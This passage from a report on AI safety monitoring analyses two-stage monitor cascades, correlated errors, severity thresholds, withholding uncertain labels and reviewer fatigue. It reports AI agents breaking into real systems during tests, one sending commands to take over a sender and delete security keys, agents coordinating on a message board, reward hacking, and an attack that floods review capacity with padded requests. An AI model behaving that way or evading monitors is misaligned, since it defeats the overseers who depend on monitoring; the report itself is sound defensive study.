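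Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, calculated daily totals for a web service that also gets 10 million requests a day. They assumed that one request in 1,000 was an attack of a kind missing from the monitor's training data. The first stage of their monitor can pass a request, raise an alarm or send the request to a slower second stage. They compared two versions of the first stage: Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, and ModernBERT, a small language model that they fine-tuned on known attacks.

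| First stage | Attacks passed as harmless, out of 10,000 | Sent to the second stage | Immediate false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 248 | 60,507 | 30,969 |
| ModernBERT | 6,509 | 99,261 | 2,664 |

About one in ten of Jev's flags (alarms and escalations combined) was a real attack, compared with about one in 30 of ModernBERT's. The company assistant's base rate is 100 times lower, so about one in a thousand of Jev's flags there would be a real attack.

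Test sets often make a monitor look much more precise than it would be in use. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) reports an agent monitor with a hit rate of 94.7% and a false-alarm rate of 11.8%. More than half of the 72 test cases were violations, so 90% of the flags were correct. With the same rates and one violation per 100,000 cases, about one flag in 12,500 would be correct.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

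The 15% precision in the example depends on the second stage rejecting nearly all of the first stage's false flags. If the second stage's developers measured the 0.5% rate on ordinary harmless exchanges, it may not hold for the harmless exchanges that reach the second stage, because the first stage has already wrongly flagged those. Both stages may flag a toxicologist's question about nerve agents, for example, for the same reason.

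If r is the correlation between the two stages' false alarms, and F₁ and F₂ are their false-alarm rates on all harmless exchanges, the share of harmless exchanges that both flag is:

F₁F₂ + r√(F₁(1 − F₁)F₂(1 − F₂))

The table uses the rates from the example and keeps the number of true flags at 86.

| Correlation between false alarms | False flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 15% |
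| 0.01 | 1,200 | 6.6% |
| 0.05 | 4,000 | 2.1% |
| 0.1 | 7,500 | 1.1% |
| 0.7 (the highest possible here) | 50,000 | 0.2% |

If the two stages made mistakes independently, both would wrongly flag only 1 in 20,000 harmless exchanges. Because that rate is so low, even a slight tendency for their mistakes to coincide greatly increases it. A correlation of 0.1, which would count as weak in most research, produces 15 times as many false flags. In the worst case, the first stage also wrongly flags everything that the second stage wrongly flags, and the second stage removes only half of the first stage's false flags.

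Two language models may well make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, and more strongly when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) calculates that if each judge is wrong 15% of the time, a majority vote cuts the error rate to about 6% when the judges err independently, but only to about 11% when their errors have a correlation of 0.6.

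Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a real two-stage monitor that checks a coding agent's actions before they run. The first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. After both stages, the system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. The second stage therefore kept about 89% of the true flags and 4.7% of the false ones. If the company assistant's second stage kept 4.7% of its false flags, precision would be 1.8%.

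Both of Anthropic's stages read the same prompt apart from the final instruction, so they could easily make the same mistakes. Anthropic doesn't report the second stage's false-alarm rate on actions that the first stage passed, so its figures can't show how much the two stages' mistakes overlap.

A cascade catches more unsafe exchanges when both stages miss the same ones, because an exchange gets through if either stage misses it. In the example, the second stage misses 10% of the exchanges that the first caught, which leaves 86 true flags. If it missed 10% of all unsafe exchanges, including every one that the first stage missed, 90 would remain. When a monitor instead raises a flag if either of two detectors fires, as with OpenAI's prompt and response checks for cybersecurity, shared misses are the problem, because an unsafe exchange gets through only if both detectors miss it.

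According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), requiring two monitors to agree helps when their false alarms are unrelated, while accepting a flag from either helps when their misses are unrelated. In its experiment on a simple grammatical task, a monitor reading a model's internal features raised some false alarms. Requiring a hand-written rule to agree removed all of them without losing any correct detections.

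This is one reason to give the stages different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from an activation probe and a text classifier were less correlated than scores from two text classifiers, although all were trained on similar data. They measured this on attempted attacks, so it is better evidence about shared misses than about shared false alarms. For escalated exchanges, their final system averages the probe and classifier scores instead of requiring both to be high, so strong evidence from one can make up for weak evidence from the other.

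### When a case is worth reviewing

Precision of 15% might be excellent or useless, depending on what a false flag costs and what a true one saves. Let c be the cost of reviewing a case, p the probability that the case belongs to a particular category of trouble, and L the avoidable loss for that category. The avoidable loss is the part of the harm that a review would prevent. Without a review, the operator can expect to lose p × L for each category, so a review is worthwhile when:

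p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … > c

Suppose a review costs 20. An exchange with a 1% chance of causing an avoidable loss of 10,000 is worth reviewing, because the expected loss is 100. An exchange with a 30% chance of causing a loss of 10 isn't, because the expected loss is 3.

The rule also gives a break-even point for the whole cascade. After the second stage, an average flag has a 14.6% chance of being real, so reviewing every flag is worthwhile if the average avoidable loss is more than about 137. If people reviewed the first stage's flags directly, the average avoidable loss would have to be more than about 21,000.

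Avoidable loss also depends on the reviewer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which people approving a coding agent's routine actions caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers of the first exchange did no better, a review would save an expected 13.6 instead of 100, so it would no longer be worth 20.

Lower precision is acceptable when the response to a flag is less burdensome than a human review. In Claude Code's auto mode, a false flag usually makes the agent retry once, looking for another way to do the task. The system brings in a person only after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. An operator could reasonably use an automatic response like this for a likely but minor problem that doesn't justify a reviewer's time.

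### Why the first stage needs to know about severity

A detector that estimates only whether trouble is present would give the two exchanges above scores of 1% and 30%. Any cut-off low enough to send the first for review would also send the second, although only the first warrants review. If harms differ in severity, the best first stage therefore needs some information about the type of trouble.

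Suppose that 10 of the day's 100 unsafe exchanges would each cause an avoidable loss of 10,000, and the other 90 would each cause an avoidable loss of 10. The monitor has an independent score for each kind, both with a d′ of 4, and the operator can accept 300 false flags a day. The table compares flagging the exchanges most likely to be unsafe with flagging those that have the highest expected loss.

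| Flag exchanges with the highest | Grave cases caught | Minor cases caught | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of any trouble | 2.8 | 44 | 28,500 |
| Expected loss | 4.9 | 0 | 49,500 |

The second monitor catches about a tenth as many unsafe exchanges but avoids 74% more loss. Minor trouble is nine times as common as grave trouble, so the first monitor uses about 92% of its false flags to look for it, while the second uses all 300 to look for grave trouble. The second monitor's overall hit rate would look very poor if all unsafe exchanges were counted equally.

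An operator can build severity into the first stage in two main ways. One is to train it to produce a single severity-weighted score, which estimates the expected loss without naming a category. The score in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* is close to this because it reflects how much harm a mistake could do. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. The probe could run at a much higher false-alarm rate as a first stage.

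The other way is to give the gravest categories separate cut-offs. When the probability of trouble is low, it is roughly the category's base rate multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A review is then worthwhile when the likelihood ratio is more than:

c / (base rate of the category × L)

Rarity and severity can cancel out, so a category that is ten times rarer than another but causes ten times the loss gets the same cut-off. Separate cut-offs are easier to adjust than a trained severity score, because an operator who decides that leaks matter more can change one number instead of retraining the detector. But every category with its own detector adds false alarms, so it makes sense to have separate detectors for a few severe categories and group the rest.

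Anthropic adjusted its safeguards in this way for Claude Fable 5.1, choosing a wider safety margin for cyber misuse because the model had become more capable in that area. It accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless work. Auto mode goes further for data leaks. Sending code or secrets to an outside destination falls into a category that its classifier is designed never to approve, even if the user asks.

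False alarms also do more harm in some categories than in others. Fable 5 used to switch to a less capable model after many harmless biology questions, including ones about lab results and symptoms. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update cut these switches by about 85%. The reduction alone doesn't show whether the classifier improved or its cut-off went up.

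A category is only a rough guide to severity. When Anthropic graded flagged coding sessions for harm from 0 to 10, overwriting a scratch file was an example of a 0 and deleting rows from a production database was an example of a 7. Both destroy data, so a category classifier could give them the same label. A monitor for data loss needs information about what the agent is deleting and whether anyone can restore it.

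A monitor can report severity separately. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude assess each conversation after responding, including whether the request may be harmful, the type of harm and a priority score for human review. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The 94% matters more to an operator who cares mainly about grave harm. But both figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out harms that both Claude and that classifier missed.

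Sometimes the type shows that trouble is harmless. *HydroJEV* (2026) describes a system that looks for attacks and faults in water networks. Its first stage may settle a case only if it identifies a normal fluctuation or a faulty sensor, because dismissing a real attack is the worst mistake. A first stage that only detected abnormality would send every faulty sensor to the second stage, even though a faulty sensor doesn't need the same investigation as an attack.

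Knowing the setting can help even before there is any sign of trouble. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's experiments, every agent run involving research and communication ended in a violation, compared with 3% to 4% of runs involving system administration or debugging. They gave each type of task its own cut-off because the same early warning sign meant very different things depending on the task. Their test tasks deliberately included opportunities for violations, so the rates wouldn't apply to ordinary work. Still, an operator usually knows the type of task without having to classify the harm.

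### What a label is worth

Knowing the type of trouble can also allow a better response after a flag. The value of the label is the expected loss under the best response chosen without it, minus the expected loss when the response can depend on it.

Suppose the assistant's monitor flags an exchange that is certainly unsafe. There is a 60% chance that it is a data leak and a 40% chance that it is a permissions breach. The operator can send it to the privacy team or the access team. The table shows the loss that remains after each response.

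| Type of trouble | Privacy team | Access team |
|---|---|---|
| Data leak | 100 | 1,000 |
| Permissions breach | 500 | 100 |

Without a label, the best choice is to send every case to the privacy team, with an expected loss of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 500 = 260. With a perfect label, every case would go to the right team and the expected loss would fall to 100, so the label is worth 160.

If the label is correct with probability a for both types, following it gives an expected loss of 800 − 700a. At 90% accuracy the loss is 170, so the label is worth 90. At 80% accuracy it is worth only 20. Below about 77%, the label is worth nothing, because the operator does better to ignore it and send everything to the privacy team.

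The label also doesn't improve the response if every flag gets the same one. Anthropic lists four reasons why a coding agent might take a dangerous action: too much initiative, an honest mistake, hidden instructions from an attacker, and a goal of its own. Auto mode blocks the action in all four cases, so identifying the reason wouldn't improve that decision. The label might still help engineers prevent the next incident, or help the agent find a safer way to do the task.

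Knowing the type of trouble can help a monitor choose which cases to review, even when it doesn't affect the response. For example, an operator who blocks everything flagged may still want to require stronger evidence to flag swearing than to flag weapons. The first stage needs only enough information to estimate severity, whereas a label used to choose a response has to distinguish between categories that call for different responses.

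### Limited staff, time and computing power

If reading a flag takes ten minutes, the 585 or so flags left after the second stage take about 98 hours a day, which is full-time work for 12 people. If the operator has staff for only 200 reviews a day and picks flags at random, they will find about 29 of the 86 unsafe exchanges. They should instead start with the flags that have the highest expected loss, which has the same effect as raising the expected loss required for a review until only 200 flags qualify. When some reviews take much longer than others, the operator should rank flags by the expected loss avoided per minute.

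An attacker can also exhaust review capacity. Kisielewicz and colleagues considered a second stage that can examine ten requests a second. If the first stage escalates 5% of ordinary traffic, 200 ordinary requests a second will fill that capacity. But when the researchers padded harmless requests with about 3,000 characters of meaningless data, Clef, a commercial model from Cloudflare, escalated 97% of them, so about ten padded requests a second would be enough. Reserving some capacity for the most serious categories would help, unless the attacker could also make harmless requests resemble those categories.

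Delay reduces the loss that a review can prevent. Suppose the exchange with a 1% chance of a loss of 10,000 is a possible leak, and the preventable loss halves every hour. The expected saving starts at 100 and drops below the review cost of 20 after about two hours and 20 minutes. After that, a review is no longer worthwhile, even though the exchange is just as likely to be a leak. Waiting for a category label also reduces the expected saving, so the wait is worthwhile only if the label improves the response by more than enough to make up for the delay.

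The amount of computation the second stage uses depends on how many cases the first stage escalates. If the first stage escalates 1% of traffic, the second stage uses more computation in total only when one of its checks uses more than 100 first-stage checks do. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the first stage of an earlier version of their cascade with a probe because that stage screened everything and so accounted for about 77% of the total computation. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation of the resulting system at about 1%.

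A cheaper first stage can lose more money than it saves if it misses more attacks. Kisielewicz and colleagues put hand-written rules in front of Jev, so that Jev checked only 20% of traffic. At their price of $25.59 per million requests, this would save a service with 10 million requests a day about $205 a day. But the combination escalated only 73% of recent attacks, compared with 98% for Jev alone. If the service received 100 such attacks a day, it would miss 25 more of them, so the saving would be worthwhile only if each missed attack cost less than about $8.

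The extra misses were also concentrated in one type of attack, attempts to get around a login. The combination escalated only 29% of these, because the rules gave most of them a score of zero, the same score they give most harmless traffic. An operator worried mainly about stolen accounts should base the decision on the 29% rather than the 73%.

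## What should happen to a flag without a reliable label?

Suppose the company assistant's monitor flags an exchange as unsafe but can't reliably classify it as a data leak or a permissions breach. The operator still has to respond. The table lists the main options, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Response | What the operator needs to know besides the flag |
|---|---|
| Log the exchange | Nothing |
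| Ask a stronger model | Nothing |
| Pause the assistant | Whether stopping halfway would do damage |
| Cut its permissions | Which permissions could cause harm that nobody can undo |
| Ask a person | Nothing for a general reviewer, but the type for an expert |
| Block the reply or action | How likely and how serious the trouble is |
| Notify someone outside | What happened and whom it affected |
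| Suspend or punish the user | What happened and whether the user caused it |

An operator can respond to a flag without a reliable label by logging the event, pausing the assistant, cutting its permissions or asking a stronger model, because these steps take few resources and usually do little lasting harm if the flag is false. The operator could stop the assistant from sending email or deleting files while still letting it read, which would limit the damage from either a leak or a breach. But pausing an assistant halfway through moving a database could leave the database unusable.

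OpenAI describes a case from July 2026 in which the UK AI Security Institute acted on little more than an anomaly. During a test of a model's hacking skills, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Staff stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour. They didn't need to know what the model was trying to do to take the first steps. It turned out that the model had used real accounts and services outside the test. Stopping a test is also much less disruptive than stopping a product that customers are using.

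A stronger model can review flags when there are too many for people to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, after Claude models had broken into real systems during tests that should have been offline. The first stage checked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and escalated 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed these and found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. At ten minutes per transcript, people would have needed about 1.5 million hours to review the same set.

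Telling an outside party requires more detail. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts Claude's unwanted actions on real websites into four types, including submitting a sensitive form and working around a restriction on data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency involved. An agency would need to know which site the model had used and what the model had done there. A notice saying only that something had gone wrong would be of little use, and a category name alone wouldn't provide those details.

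Punishing a user because of a flag without a reliable label is even riskier. If the assistant emails customer records to an outsider, a suspension might be justified if the user asked it to, but the user has done nothing wrong if the assistant acted on its own initiative. The label "data leak" alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

### When to withhold the label

A classifier that has to name a category will name one even when it has little to go on. The alternative is a reject option, which lets it withhold the label. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for this in 1970. Let p be the probability of the most likely category, w the cost of a wrong label and r the cost of withholding one. Using the label has an expected cost of (1 − p)w, so the classifier should give it only when that is less than r, or:

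p > 1 − r/w

The odd exchange from the start of this report had probabilities of 0.25 for weapons, 0.20 for a leak and 0.15 for a permissions breach. Suppose a presence detector has flagged it, and assume for now that the flag is correct. Dividing each probability by their total, 0.60, gives 42%, 33% and 25%. A wrong label carries a loss of 500, because the wrong team spends time on the exchange while the right one waits. Withholding the label carries a loss of 150, because a general reviewer has to read the exchange first. The monitor should therefore name a type only if its probability is above 1 − 150/500, or 70%.

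| | Weapons | Leak | Permissions | Expected cost of using the top label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category classifier | 42% | 33% | 25% | 292 |
| After a stronger model reads the exchange | 5% | 55% | 40% | 225 |

The classifier's best guess is well below 70%, so the monitor withholds the label, cuts the assistant's permission to send email and sends the flag to a stronger model. That model almost rules out weapons but can't distinguish between the other two types. Acting on its best guess would still cost more than 150, so the flag goes to a queue marked "unknown type" for a general reviewer to read. Although the second reading didn't produce a label, it leaves the operator with little reason to call a weapons expert.

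Some wrong labels usually do more harm than others. In the earlier example with two teams, sending a leak to the access team did much more harm than sending a breach to the privacy team. Suppose a general reviewer could always find the right team at an extra cost of 90. The operator should then send a flag straight to the privacy team if the probability of a leak is above 77.5%, straight to the access team if it is below 10%, and to the reviewer otherwise. Labeling a flag a permissions breach requires more confidence, at least 90%, because that mistake does more harm.

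This all depends on accurate probabilities, which an operator can check against past cases. Of the flags labeled with about 80% probability, roughly four in five should have been labeled correctly. Even a classifier that passes this check can be overconfident about new kinds of trouble, so the reject option works better for flags that fit two categories than for flags that fit none. An operator who also measures how far each flag is from known examples could send both kinds to the queue and record why each one is there. A reviewer can settle a flag that fits two categories by reading it closely, while a flag that fits none may need a new category.

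### What reviewers miss when trouble is rare

People who read the queue will see mostly harmless exchanges, which makes them worse at catching the harmful ones. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) recounts the best-known demonstration, which Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005. People missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

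Experts also miss more when targets are rare. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes a study in which radiologists read 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. Over many months, the researchers also slipped the same cases into a hospital's normal workload, where cancer was rare. Radiologists there missed about 30% of the cancers, more than twice the rate when half the cases showed cancer, and raised somewhat fewer false alarms.

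For the company assistant, 86 unsafe exchanges a day reach reviewers after the monitor's second stage. Reviewers who missed 7% of them would find 80, and reviewers who missed 30% would find 60. The actual miss rate might fall between these two, because about 15% of the queue is unsafe, not 1%.

Reviewers could miss rare targets because they become worse at telling them from harmless cases, or because they become more reluctant to say "yes". *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out which. When targets were rare, people's cut-off for saying "yes" rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, which is a very large effect. Their ability to tell targets from harmless cases, measured by d′, didn't reliably change. The results didn't clearly differ between professionals and novices. Small studies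 tended to find bigger shifts, so the true average may be lower. Few studies used targets rarer than 1%.

Searchers also tend to give up sooner when targets are rare, which a change in cut-off doesn't explain. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's attention drifted while they searched, and instead attributed most misses of rare targets to those lapses. If they are right, giving reviewers shorter shifts would help more than asking them to be less strict.

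Telling reviewers how each case turned out can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found that the cut-off rose by about one standard deviation more when people got feedback after every image than when they got none. Most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect nothing. Withholding feedback is also risky. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people gradually widened their idea of the target as it became rarer. For a safety reviewer, that would mean treating more harmless exchanges as unsafe. Summaries after a batch of cases might be a compromise. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect from such summaries, but those estimates all came from one publication.

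Kunar and colleagues tried to reverse the shift by giving people false feedback. Sixty people without medical training looked for cancers in 500 mammograms, 20 of which had one. Some were told after each block that they were missing about 40% of cancers and that most people missed 20%. They then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and their d′ didn't change. When another group was told it was doing badly on both kinds of error, false alarms went up and misses didn't go down. An honest approach worked better in a later experiment, where stressing the medical importance of the task reduced misses.

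### Test cases and fuller queues

Airports mix fake threats into baggage scans to train screeners and check their performance. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. Their 102 participants looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays that always had a T, followed by feedback, raised the hit rate on the other 250. False alarms stayed below about 2%, so people weren't just saying "yes" more often.

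When people searched for both Ts and Os, the benefit was greatest for whichever letter appeared more often in the test cases. Eye tracking suggested that the test cases drew people's eyes toward items that looked like the practised target, rather than making them search more thoroughly. An operator who adds known data leaks to the review queue as test cases may therefore make reviewers better mainly at finding data leaks. This helps least with the unknown-type queue, because operators can't write test cases for types of trouble they haven't thought of.

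A first stage that removes harmless exchanges also raises the share of true cases, without adding fake ones. Caruso and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much this could help. In their data, the cut-off shifted by about 0.054 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference in target frequency between the rare condition and one with targets in about half the images. At that rate, raising the share of unsafe exchanges in the queue from 2% to 15% would reduce the shift by about 0.7 standard deviations, out of an average of 1.8. The plausible range is wide, from about 0.2 to 1.2.

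There are several reasons to doubt that reviewers would benefit this much:

- **More hits can come with more false alarms.** Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared having two people check each image with having one person check it alongside many extra images that always had a target. The extra images raised the share with targets from 4% to 44%. Hits and false alarms both increased, with no clear gain in d′.
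- **The extra targets may have to be of the right kind.** Chen and Howe describe an earlier experiment in which a water bottle appeared in 44% of scans, but people were no better at finding a gun that appeared in 1%. A queue full of minor trouble might likewise leave reviewers unprepared for a rare grave case.
- **The effect can return at the next decision.** Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people first picked the item most like the target, then decided whether it really was one. The low-prevalence effect came back in the second decision, which is the one a safety reviewer makes.

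None of these experiments tested a monitor's first stage, which also removes the easy harmless cases and leaves those that most resemble trouble. Reviewers' d′ could therefore fall even as their willingness to say "yes" recovers. An operator could test this by putting the same unsafe exchanges into queues with different amounts of filtering and comparing how many of them reviewers catch in each.

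A second reviewer is another option. Adding one reduced the low-prevalence effect in some experiments, but in others the second reviewer tended to miss the same targets as the first.

### False alarms, graded alarms and wrong labels

Reviewers may also stop taking flags seriously. In 1995, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton reported that about 90% of participants in an experiment responded to a share of alarms roughly equal to the share that were real. If the assistant's reviewers did the same, they would open about 15% of the flags. Unless they could tell at a glance which flags were real, they would find about 13 of the 86 unsafe exchanges. This estimate extrapolates beyond the experiment, in which at least a quarter of the alarms were real and people had another task to do at the same time.

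OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking, where an agent games the scoring of a task instead of doing it. The article also cites 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. At that rate 40% of flags are real, far more than the assistant's 15%, but a large enough number of flags could still overwhelm reviewers.

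False alarms don't always make people ignore real ones. Wickens and colleagues looked at almost 500 collision alerts at five US air traffic control centres in 2009. Nearly half of the alerts were false. Controllers at the centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored the true ones or responded to them more slowly. Controllers could see the aircraft on their screens and often acted before the alert. A reviewer with the full transcript also has independent evidence, but reading it takes much longer than checking a screen.

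A graded alarm shows how likely trouble is, so people don't have to treat every flag alike. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested this in 1988 with people who steered a moving marker while watching a set of numbers for a signal. Alarms that showed likelihood, by colour or by a spoken message, helped people divide their attention between the two tasks. But people don't always use such information well. Bartlett and McCarley (2019) gave people an aid that was right 93% of the time and showed its certainty in several formats. The format made no difference, and people still benefited much less from the aid than they could have.

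Grading also shifts the risk to the lower grades, because reviewers who learn that "unlikely" flags are nearly always false may skip a serious case with that grade. Grading flags by expected loss would reduce this danger.

Wrong labels can do more damage than missing ones. In an experiment reported by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from about 82% to 45%. The categories were levels of suspicion, so a wrong suggestion was more like a monitor giving the wrong severity than the wrong type.

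Wolfe describes two findings that apply more directly to naming the type of trouble. In one, radiologists searched chest scans for small white lung nodules, and only four of 24 reported a gorilla picture the researchers had added. In the other, finding one abnormality made people less likely to report a second. A reviewer who receives a flag marked "data leak" might look for leaked data, find some, and miss that the assistant had also given itself new permissions.

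Mostly accurate machine advice can be worth having even if it sometimes misleads, so these risks don't justify hiding everything a monitor produces. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, which Lång and colleagues reported in 2023, radiologists who had an AI system's risk scores and marks found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under standard double reading. False alarms were about equally common, and the radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. The case for withholding a label applies when the monitor assigns it a low probability.

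An explanation may be more useful than a doubtful label. The self-assessments that Zhang and colleagues describe include a one-sentence reason for the assessment and a note on whether Claude refused. The reason could show a reviewer where to start reading, although a wrong one could mislead them too. The note helps reviewers set priorities, since a refused request usually leaves less harm to prevent. When the type is uncertain, an operator could also ask reviewers to record their own view of it before showing them the monitor's label.

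### How AI companies review flags

OpenAI has published details of how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026 that a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end, including the agent's reasoning and tool use. It assigns the behaviour a category and a severity level, and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers from OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident response teams. About 1,000 conversations reached moderate severity and needed human review during the period OpenAI described.

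The 30 minutes doesn't include the time a person takes to read the case and act. If the avoidable loss from a leak halves every hour, as in the earlier example, 29% of it can no longer be avoided by the time a reviewer can start. This kind of review suits investigation better than prevention, so an agent that could leak data also needs a monitor that can pause it during the session.

A recent model used as a monitor might not report a model like itself. An OpenAI researcher has said that the company checks each session several times with different monitors, including older models.

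People may disagree about what happened in a flagged session even after reading it. One of OpenAI's agents received hundreds of automated messages asking for the time. It eventually replied with instructions meant to take control of whatever was sending the messages, including a command to delete security keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack, while one outside reader thought the model was trying to make the messages stop. A reviewer could sensibly end such a session and remove the agent's access without settling the question. Engineers trying to prevent a repeat would need an answer, because confusion and deliberate manipulation call for different fixes.

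Reviewers can also see a warning sign and do nothing. OpenAI later disclosed that several times, including in late May 2026, one of its teams saw agents using a message board to communicate. The team let the work continue and didn't report what it had seen to anyone more senior. OpenAI stepped in only after models attacked the company's own systems in July. People can easily ignore an odd observation when nobody is clearly responsible for it, so a queue for flags of unknown type needs a named owner. It also needs a deadline after which an unresolved flag goes to someone with the authority to stop the work, even if the flag's type is still unknown.

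## How can the two parts be tested separately and together?

An operator who wants to improve a monitor needs to know whether the presence detector or the category classifier is failing, and overall accuracy can't show this. Suppose two monitors check the same 1,000 test exchanges, of which 800 are safe, 100 are data leaks and 100 are permissions breaches. A monitor is right if it passes a safe exchange or flags an unsafe one with the correct category.

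| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, passed | 792 | 792 |
| Safe, flagged | 8 | 8 |
| Unsafe, flagged with the right name | 140 | 140 |
| Unsafe, flagged with the wrong name | 10 | 50 |
| Unsafe, missed | 50 | 10 |
| Overall accuracy | 93.2% | 93.2% |

Monitor A misses a quarter of the unsafe exchanges but nearly always names the type correctly when it catches one. Monitor B misses few but names the wrong type for about a quarter of those it catches. A monitor that never raised a flag would still score 80% on this test and 99.999% on the company assistant's real traffic.

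Overall accuracy can hide a complete failure on one category. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026) tested models that process images and text on road scenes from Bangladesh. The model that judged severity most accurately overall, at 61.2%, recognized none of the 58 high-severity scenes.

### Four measures

Four measures separate the two kinds of failure. To illustrate the third, suppose the tester also runs the category classifier on the missed exchanges, and it correctly classifies 40 of Monitor A's 50 and 5 of Monitor B's 10.

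| Measure | How to compute it | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Flagged unsafe ÷ all unsafe | 75% | 95% |
| Label accuracy on detected cases | Correctly named ÷ flagged unsafe | 93% | 74% |
| Label accuracy on missed cases | Correctly named ÷ missed unsafe | 80% | 50% |
| Joint rate | Flagged and correctly named ÷ all unsafe | 70% | 70% |

The joint rate is the hit rate multiplied by the label accuracy on detected cases, so it hides the difference between these monitors, as overall accuracy does.

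**Hit rate** should be reported at a fixed, low false-alarm rate. The area under the ROC curve is a poor substitute because it includes cut-offs that no operator would use. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested probes that predict whether an agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. One probe had an area of 0.92 but caught none of 38 unsafe cases at a cut-off meant to allow 5% false alarms.

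The tester also has to decide whether to count each check or each task as one case. If a monitor checks every safe task ten times, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, it will interrupt about 40% of safe tasks. An operator who cares how many tasks are interrupted should measure false alarms per task.

**Label accuracy on detected cases** can favour a monitor that catches only obvious trouble, which is easier to name. The evaluation of *EMBGuard* (2026), a monitor for robots, has this problem because it scored labels only on the steps the monitor flagged. Mo and colleagues avoid it by scoring categories on every truly unsafe case. Another option is to compare two monitors' labels on the exchanges that both flagged.

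**Label accuracy on missed cases** can be measured only if the monitor must name a type even when it reports no trouble, as in the tests on Gemma. With two equally common types, guessing would be right 50% of the time, so Monitor A's 80% means that it still had some evidence about the type in the exchanges it missed. As with the ten-channel monitor, that alone wouldn't help the operator find those exchanges.

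### Harms that aren't on the list

Researchers who study open-set classification use a curve that combines naming known categories with rejecting unknown ones. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018) introduced it, adapting a curve from face recognition. For each cut-off, it plots two rates:

- **Correct classification rate:** the share of known cases that get the right label with a score above the cut-off.
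- **False positive rate:** the share of unknown cases that get any known label with a score above the cut-off.

Suppose a test has 200 leaks and breaches, plus 50 cases of fraud, which isn't on the classifier's list. At a cut-off of 0.7, the classifier correctly names 120 of the 200 and mislabels 10 of the frauds as a listed type, so the curve passes through 60% correct at 20% false positives. At 0.9, it might correctly name 70 and mislabel two frauds, so the curve would pass through 35% correct at 4% false positives.

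An ordinary ROC curve for known against unknown cases doesn't measure how well the classifier tells the known classes apart, as *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) points out. The area under the open-set curve can't exceed the classifier's accuracy on known classes, according to *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026), so a classifier that is bad at naming gets a low score even if it rejects unknowns perfectly. That study therefore also measures performance at one cut-off, chosen on separate validation data.

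The standard curve gives a classifier credit for not assigning a listed name to an unlisted harm such as fraud, even if the monitor then passes the fraud as safe. A tester should therefore keep safe exchanges separate from unlisted harms, and report how many of the unlisted harms the monitor flags and how many of those flags carry a misleading name.

*Jev-IDS* (2026) has a test set with the three groups needed for these tests: 874 normal network connections, 826 attacks of known types and 300 attacks of types missing from the training data. But its detectors choose among five broad traffic categories, and the new attacks still belong to those categories. Leaving a whole category of harm out of the training data would make the test harder.

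### Varying the strength of the signal

Psychologists measure detection and identification thresholds by making a pattern fainter. Testers can do the equivalent for a monitor by making unsafe content less explicit or adding more harmless text around it.

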